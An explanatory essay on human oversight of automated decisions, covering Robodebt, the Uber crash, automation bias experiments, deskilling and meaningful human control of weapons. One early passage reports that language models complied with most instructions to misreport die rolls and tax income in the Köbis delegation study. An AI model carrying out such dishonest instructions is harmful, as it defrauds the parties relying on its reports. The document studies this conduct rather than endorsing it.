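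A vague instruction can offer cover too. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Only the participants saw the rolls, so they could lie. About 95% were honest when they reported the results themselves. Others had a machine do the reporting, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

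| How participants instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote an explicit rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it on | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people obtain a lie without spelling it out. Nobody in the experiment could punish them, so it shows how people protect their opinion of themselves rather than how they escape blame from others. It also doesn't show that people would rather ask a machine to cheat than ask a person. In a later experiment, participants wrote ordinary instructions to human and machine agents and requested about as much cheating from both. The difference was also small in a similar game about taxes, where participants wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

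Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models that Köbis and colleagues tested complied with about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and an explicit ban on misreporting reduced their compliance, so those rates may not hold for current systems. The human refusals matter either way, because a caseworker who won't carry out an unlawful instruction protects claimants in a way that tests of how many errors she spots don't measure.

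In all these experiments, somebody knew about the outcome and could trace it to a decision. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI can make real failures harder to see. In Niu's account, an official still signs the decision, but the judgement has already been made by whatever selected the records and drafted the decision, and the organisation corrects mistakes internally before they cause a scandal. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. But capable governments may simply have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents can't distinguish that from better concealment.

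### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme recovered money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Government staff had previously investigated mismatches between the income a person declared each fortnight and the annual income that employers reported to the tax office. From 2016, software sent letters asking people to explain the difference online. If they didn't, it spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

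Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the rest of the year. The software would assign her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and bill her for benefits she had been entitled to. The government raised at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019.

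The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The scheme worked as an accountability sink. Recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, and the first letters left out the phone number of the team that handled such cases. The software did not learn. It divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, as its designers intended, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. Government lawyers had also warned in 2014 that the method might not be lawful. People could still deflect blame onto "the system", even though its behaviour was predictable.

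The commission's evidence suggests that the government automated the work to save money rather than to have a machine to blame, because officials proposed the scheme as a budget saving. The commission also documented efforts to avoid blame, but these involved people concealing facts. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out the legal problem, and officials later misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints.

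The government eventually refunded the money it had collected and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, followed by another A$475 million in 2025. Taxpayers covered these costs, mostly after the responsible officials and ministers had moved on. In the worked example, the institution is a single actor that weighs the penalty against the cost of review, but in a real department the person who saves 3 by skipping review is seldom the one who later pays the penalty of 100.

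Political blame can reach as high as the cabinet. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) recounts how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, with dual nationality as one of its risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Mark Rutte, who led that cabinet, still won the election two months later and led the next one. According to government reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation payments. Frimpong adds that officials may keep relying on an algorithm's justifications after it is withdrawn to avoid blame. This is plausible, but he gives no example from the Dutch case.

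### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Elish describes how attention turned to her within days, when the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described how the car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and how Uber's set-up disabled the automatic emergency braking of the Volvo it had modified whenever Uber's own software was driving. Elish cites reporting that the Volvo's system would otherwise have stopped the car in time.

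The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, found that the probable cause was that Vasquez, the driver, was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, and noted that the company had reduced the operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash. Prosecutors had already found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

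The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact, so Vasquez was more than a nominal overseer. But only the driver faced prosecution, although Uber had decided how the software would brake, how many people would sit in the car and how closely to supervise them. In that respect the case fits Elish's concept well, but it fits the 80% in the worked example less well because Uber settled with Herzberg's family, suspended its tests for months and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

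Uber also needed safety drivers because its software could not yet drive safely alone. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the company put Vasquez in the car to take the blame. Elish's account doesn't require such intent, since she writes that a crumple zone can form accidentally or intentionally. One formed without any apparent scheme after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on that model, but American news reports led with the pilots' confusion. Elish links this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over control in the specified way, so any remaining failure appears to be the pilot's.

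Blame avoidance is therefore hard to infer from who ended up with the blame, and equally hard to infer from the removal of reviewers, since cost also explains that. A deployer that keeps paying for reviewers who prevent nothing looks more suspicious, but the law may require them, as state rules required Cigna to have doctors sign its denials. Internal documents would be better evidence. So would deployers' response to a change in liability law that didn't affect wages or software prices, because any resulting change in their use of reviewers could hardly be about cost.

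### When a named reviewer is worth having

The wish to avoid blame can also lead a deployer to review decisions properly. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that organisations record every consequential AI decision before acting on it, naming the person who decided and noting who challenged the decision and what they said. The record would defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not one where somebody overrode a warning without giving a written reason. They stress that the name is meant to keep committees from obscuring who made a decision, and that one person shouldn't carry the blame for a whole institution's failure.

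In the worked example, even a record that protected the institution completely would not make careful review worthwhile at a penalty of 100, because the review alone costs 3 and having no review costs 2. At a penalty of 160, having no review costs 3.2, so complete protection would make the review worthwhile. At lower penalties, customers could make up the difference by paying more for decisions that somebody had checked. Eguiluz and colleagues argue that accountability brings companies consumer trust and legal certainty. They draw on the history of regulation in aviation and medicine, where safety rules and public confidence grew together, but they don't measure how much more customers would pay.

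If customers see only that a person signed, such rewards would produce more signatures without more checking. Suppose customers pay an extra 2 for any decision with a human reviewer. Careful review then costs the deployer 1.5 instead of 3.5, but nominal review goes from costing 0.6 to earning 1.4. Eguiluz and colleagues warn that overseers without training, competence or authority may be worse than none, because they give decisions false legitimacy.

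The judge in the Cigna case refused early on to treat a doctor's click as a decision, which suggests that courts can reduce this advantage. If that view prevails, keeping a reviewer in name only could increase a deployer's liability. But it took journalists to reveal how quickly Cigna's doctors signed, and most customers will never see such figures.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations publish information that is harder to produce without real review, including how many decisions people challenged, how many changed as a result, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop the system. Nobody has yet tested whether these proposals work, and a reviewer could reverse a few decisions at random to look diligent. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that personal accountability can also make people too cautious, and give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death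 rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, a caseworker who is held accountable for mistaken payments but not for mistaken refusals has a reason to refuse every doubtful claim.

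## Automation bias and the loss of skill

Suppose the caseworker at the benefits office, unlike a nominal reviewer, has the bank records, half an hour per file and the authority to refuse. She may still approve a wrong recommendation because of automation bias, which includes both following the software's advice against the evidence and missing problems it does not flag. A deployer can therefore give a human reviewer real power and still get much less protection than it expects.

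### Two kinds of error

In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a caseworker stops a payment because the software recommends it, even though the bank statement on her screen plainly belongs to somebody else. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software raised no alert. For example, the caseworker overlooks a forged payslip that she would have spotted when she still read every file. Requiring her to approve every stopped payment gives her a chance to prevent the first error but not the second.

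Psychologists also use the term complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it has usually worked. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Researchers define the two terms differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. Others count both as automation bias, so error rates from different papers don't always measure the same thing.

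Following a machine is often right. If software is right about 99% of claims and a caseworker alone is right about 90%, she is justified in usually following it, even though she will sometimes repeat its mistakes. Her trust becomes automation bias when she follows the software despite contrary evidence in front of her, or relies on it more than its record warrants.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject automated advice they have good reason to accept. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

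### The flight-simulator experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared two groups doing a simulated flying task, one with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions and one without. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

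The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. Skitka doesn't report how the unaided group did on the six events in the third row, but the other figures imply it.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
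| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of the wrong instructions although an accurate gauge was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited this disparity as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But the aided group did better overall. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true for the events that the aid got wrong but not for all events combined.

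Which group did better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The aid prevented about 11.2 mistakes on ordinary events and caused about 6.2 on the events where it failed. If a mistake caused by the aid does more than 1.8 times as much harm as one it prevents, the students were better off without it. An aid can therefore improve average performance and still raise the risk of disaster, if the unusual situations in which it fails are also the dangerous ones.

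On average, the students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 48 pairs work together, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. Neither the second person nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.8 out of 6 with ordinary training to 2.6, but had no significant effect on omissions. However, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which they found in experts and teams as well as in novices working alone. The two findings are compatible, because students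 who knew about the problem still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

### Why a reasonable reviewer stops checking

The students had little at stake beyond course credit, and they also had a joystick task that demanded their attention. A reviewer in that position may have a good reason not to check. She can weigh the effort of checking against what she would lose from an error, just as a deployer does when deciding whether a review is worthwhile, but her effort and loss are different from the deployer's.

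Suppose that 1% of the software's recommendations are wrong and that an operator detects 80% of errors when she checks. She loses 100 units from an uncaught error, through reprimands and lost sleep, and 5 units from each check, through effort and delayed work. A check is worth only 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 units to her, so she skips it. If society would lose 1,000,000 units from the error, the same check is worth 8,000 units to society. Skipping the check is sensible given her own losses, so whether she trusts the software too much depends on whose losses we count.

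With these numbers, she checks only if more than 6.25% of recommendations are wrong, so better software can let more errors through because she stops checking it.

| Software's error rate | Value of a check to her | Does she check? | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | Yes | 2% |
| 7% | 5.6 | Yes | 1.4% |
| 5% | 4 | No | 5% |
| 2% | 1.6 | No | 2% |
| 1% | 0.8 | No | 1% |

If an office's software errs in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 2% of cases end up with uncaught errors. If the software's error rate then halves to 5% and she stops checking as a result, that share rises to 5%. Without her checks, the office does better than it did at first only if the software's error rate falls below 2%. Real reviewers don't stop checking all at once, so the rise would be smoother, but uncaught errors would still increase.

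An opinion article on the World Economic Forum's website, *The oversight paradox*, argues that more capable AI makes oversight weaker. The table supports this, since the reviewer ends up catching nothing. Unlike the article, it shows the total number of errors still falling if the software becomes good enough. The concern is then the remaining errors, because nobody is looking for them and some may be far worse than average.

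The caseworker has even less reason to check for omissions. To find the forged payslip, she would have to read files the software has already cleared. If one in a thousand contains a problem, the expected benefit to her of reading a file is 0.08, while the effort is still 5.

All this assumes that she knows the error rate, and she often can't. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual doctors couldn't see this because they met the alerts one patient at a time. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical training,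 also report that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. This fits the calculation, since a harder check takes more effort.

A deployer might try to fix this by raising the reviewer's own loss. At a 1% error rate, she would check if her loss from an error exceeded 625. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried something like this with professional pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing instrument readings that had never appeared, which is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort. Automation bias comes partly from incentives and partly from misperception.

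### Doctors and wrong advice

The best-known medical experiment dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

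| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not isolate the harm done by bad advice, because good advice presumably raised the scores in the first column, and radiologists might have made some of the mistakes in the second column without any advice.

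Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, show how much that second point can matter. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In about half of them, a system built on the language model GPT-4o listened and displayed suggestions. In the rest, it ran in the background without showing the doctors anything. When the system was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time, while doctors who couldn't see it made the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. Bad advice therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points of the 55.8%, and with so few doctors, even that difference could be due to chance. Overall, doctors did better with the system, including the correct diagnosis in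 their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. However, the doctors who worked without it had no reference works either, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

On errors of omission, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. This is better evidence of harm than the Dratsch figures because the study compared each reader's results with and without prompts, but ten readers is a small sample and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

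In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount. This suggests that automation bias may reflect how people take advice in general rather than a specific deference to machines. The consequences can still differ, because a faulty model gives the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it, while a human adviser misleads only a few colleagues.

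Training offers uncertain protection against automation bias. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a language model on six written cases. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained serious planted errors, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Sánchez points out that because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

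Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of the advice matters. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists had no help, and the rest saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. Only the explanations made a significant difference, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help.

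| Form of advice | Gain in accuracy over no help | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help physicians find errors in the model's output. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with an explanation as with a bare answer. The model was also right more often when it explained its steps (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so some of the gain may come from better advice. The rates for wrong diagnoses are based on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each group, and the ranked list may have done badly because of which cases its first entry got wrong.

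### Cadets and civilians

Most of these experiments involve medicine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, designed one for national security and ran it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

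People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. The result for people with the most background is less certain than the result for those with the least, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, although the measure of background also included experience and familiarity.

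In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of all these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Counting only those in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, background in AI and skill at the task, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

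The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) as when they read that it was still in testing (4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public. This is encouraging evidence that automation bias varies with training or selection, but it doesn't show which of the two made the difference. The two groups also took part three years apart, one before the release of ChatGPT and one after. A cadet identifying one aircraft with a clear guide has a much easier check to make than an officer with an intelligence file. The experiment could not measure omissions, because every opportunity to change an answer came with a recommendation.

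Kahn and colleagues report much more aversion than bias, with participants rejecting correct advice in about 45% of rounds in both groups. That figure is probably too high, because they seem to have counted it as rejecting correct advice when cadets kept a first answer that was already right. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, we would expect about 519 rounds with AI advice, and the researchers analysed 516.

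### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

A deployer that adds a human reviewer to an AI system hopes the pair will outperform the system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 separate results. On average, the pair did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed signs of gains.

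The result of pairing people with AI depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%, so people overruled the AI too often when it was right. In another on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers contribute most where they could do the work themselves, and less as AI becomes better at it than they are.

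Later medical trials fit the first pattern better than the second. Sánchez reports that Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which is not a clear difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so requiring a physician to approve its answers on these cases could have reduced accuracy. But the relevant facts had already been selected for the written cases, whereas physicians seeing patients have to identify them. Both Spitzer and colleagues and Cusacovich and colleagues found that doctors did better with AI than without it, but neither study was mainly testing doctors with AI against AI alone, so these gains do not settle whether adding a doctor improves on the AI.

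An average score also hides how severe individual errors are, which matters most for catastrophe. Suppose a system makes 20 small errors and one fatal one in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who stops the fatal error but makes 30 correct decisions wrong lowers the average, yet may still be well worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues' result is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a human in the loop improves routine decisions, but a weaker reason to remove people from decisions where a single error could be irreversible.

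### From the laboratory to practice

Experimenters plant errors often enough to measure how people respond to them. In the Dratsch experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists misrated 80.2% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, or 24% of all the mammograms in that part of the experiment. If only 1% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had reacted the same way, that 24% would have been 0.8%.

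Radiologists in practice might not react the same way as those in an experiment. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The radiologists in the experiment came to trust the system after ten correct suggestions, and a working radiologist may see thousands. She will therefore meet fewer wrong recommendations than a participant in an experiment, but may be more likely to accept each one. On the other hand, she knows that a patient's life depends on her, which was not true of the experimental readings.

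In the largest trial of AI in actual practice, a deployer cut human review nearly in half, and the patients appear to have been better off. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that Sánchez describes, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to reading with AI support. With AI, radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include the ones that screening missed, were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

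The findings of MASAI and the eye-tracking study are compatible. Readers using an AI may overlook more of the cancers it misses and still find more in total, if it misses few and points out many that they would have overlooked. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check, such as a marked region on an image that a radiologist can inspect herself. Checking a fluent written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would also explain why Goh's physicians gained almost nothing from access to an AI that was better at diagnosis than they were.

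### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation also changes people over years, which a short experiment can't capture. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

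People are poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People are even less prepared to take over, because physical skills and the ability to recall the right knowledge quickly both decline without use. The system also usually hands over control when something has gone wrong, so an operator whose skills have declined faces a task that requires more than ordinary skill.

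She will also lack situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who has been controlling a process by hand already knows how it got to its present state, but one who has only been watching has to work that out before she can act. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to do so within moments, from instruments that disagreed.

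Bainbridge also noted that organisations give decisions to computers because computers can weigh more factors more quickly, so a person checking those decisions can't repeat the work in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She warned that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

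### Measured loss of skill

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument, since they have flown with extensive automation for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles and that oversight depends on, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The study had no measurements from before the pilots' automated careers, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

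During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

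This is a relative fall of about a fifth in a measure that matters to patients, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences. But the study was not randomised. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, particularly if doctors tended to use the AI on patients at higher risk. The season or some other change at the centres might also have contributed. Even if AI caused the whole drop, three months is too short to tell whether the doctors had lost skill or had got used to waiting for the marker on the screen, a habit that might disappear within weeks. Sánchez searched four databases for direct evidence of skill loss among doctors and found only this study.

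A hospital could accept such a loss if the system more than made up for it. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, AI support raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If that gain of 14.4 points and the Polish loss of 6 points applied to the same doctors, the system would improve detection overall as long as they used it in more than about 30% of procedures. Everyday care could easily meet that condition. Oversight is harder to protect because it depends on what the doctors would notice if the system failed, which their results with AI support do not measure.

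Liu and colleagues distinguish deskilling, in which experienced people lose an ability, from "never-skilling", in which beginners never acquire it because AI does the exercises that would have taught them. In their example, a student asks a language model to list the possible causes of a patient's breathlessness and so never learns to tell heart trouble from lung trouble. The best experimental evidence of never-skilling comes from outside medicine. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems than students without GPT-4, but 17% worse on a later exam that neither group could use it for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The students were learning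 for weeks, not training for a profession, so the size of the effect may not carry over to new staff, but the exam results show that good performance with AI can conceal a lack of learning.

### Why a deployer can't simply bring reviewers back

A manager who cuts human review may not realize that the decision can become hard to reverse. If the software performs badly after a month, the office can make caseworkers read the files again. This may no longer work after ten years, even if the office has kept every position filled.

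Suppose that 15% of caseworkers leave each year and that their replacements learn the job with the software. After five years, only 44% of the staff will ever have judged a claim without it. After ten years, only 20% will have, or two people in an office of ten. If those two have kept their skills and each can train two colleagues a year, it will take two years before all ten can review a file properly. Even then, the office would need 100 competent reviewers to handle 1,200 flagged claims a day.

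Reviewers who lose skill also have less reason to check. When 1% of recommendations were wrong, the caseworker who caught 80% of errors with 5 units of effort per file had to face a personal loss of more than 625 units per missed error for checking to be worthwhile. If she now catches only 30% and takes three times as long, that threshold rises to 15 ÷ (0.01 × 0.3) = 5,000. Ordering her to review every file more carefully would mostly slow down her approvals.

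The office might not notice any of this beforehand. It measures how well caseworkers do with the software, and those results may have improved every year. To find out how well they do alone, it would have to turn the software off for some real claims and accept more mistakes on them. Retraining would require the same, so a manager who proposes it would have to justify a known increase in errors this year to protect against a failure that may never come. The claimants affected by those errors could reasonably object.

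## What makes human control meaningful

A caseworker who no longer knows how to judge a claim can still refuse to sign it. Whether she controls the decision depends on what control requires, which people have debated most fully for weapons.

### From a campaign demand to a definition

In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, his ministry had published a doctrine note that called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensors without a person's approval, and said this could be entirely legal. The two statements are compatible if setting a weapon's mission is enough to control it.

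The British campaign group Article 36 objected a month later in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). It argued that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control that means only this excludes nothing. The group called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The people planning an attack would need information about the area, the reasons for suggesting each target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's effects. An operator would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the group with putting the term "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate.

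Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, developed the idea in a briefing for diplomats. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer tells her to, without understanding why, is not in control either. They then list four elements of control:

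- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

For Roff and Moyes, "timely" intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may do the intervening, so an operator need not be able to stop every weapon in flight. But a person must judge and order each new attack before a machine may go on to it. In the law of armed conflict, an attack is the unit of action that commanders must assess for legality, and it may include several shots at several objects. Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be. An army that called a month of strikes across a province a single attack would need only one judgement.

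Article 36 (2016) therefore stresses area and time. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is under less control, because its commander can predict less. Suppose unexpected civilian vehicles enter a region at a rate of one per 100 square kilometres per hour. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for an hour has about a 1% chance of encountering one. If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, it will encounter ten on average.

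### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their account on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, a person has the control that responsibility requires if the process behind her action responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who agrees that he should help someone in the street but can't go out fails to respond to reasons. Someone who acts because of brainwashing responds to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to whole systems of people and machines.

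Their tracking condition requires a system to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The condition also covers what the system would do if the facts were different, so good results alone don't satisfy it. For example, one image classifier successfully told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. If a commander would call off an attack because of children nearby, a weapon under her control has to behave differently when children are present.

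The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver who has lost control of himself is still responsible because his condition traces back to his choice to drink. The same person must meet both requirements, so if the programmers know a weapon's limits but think that only the commander is responsible, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

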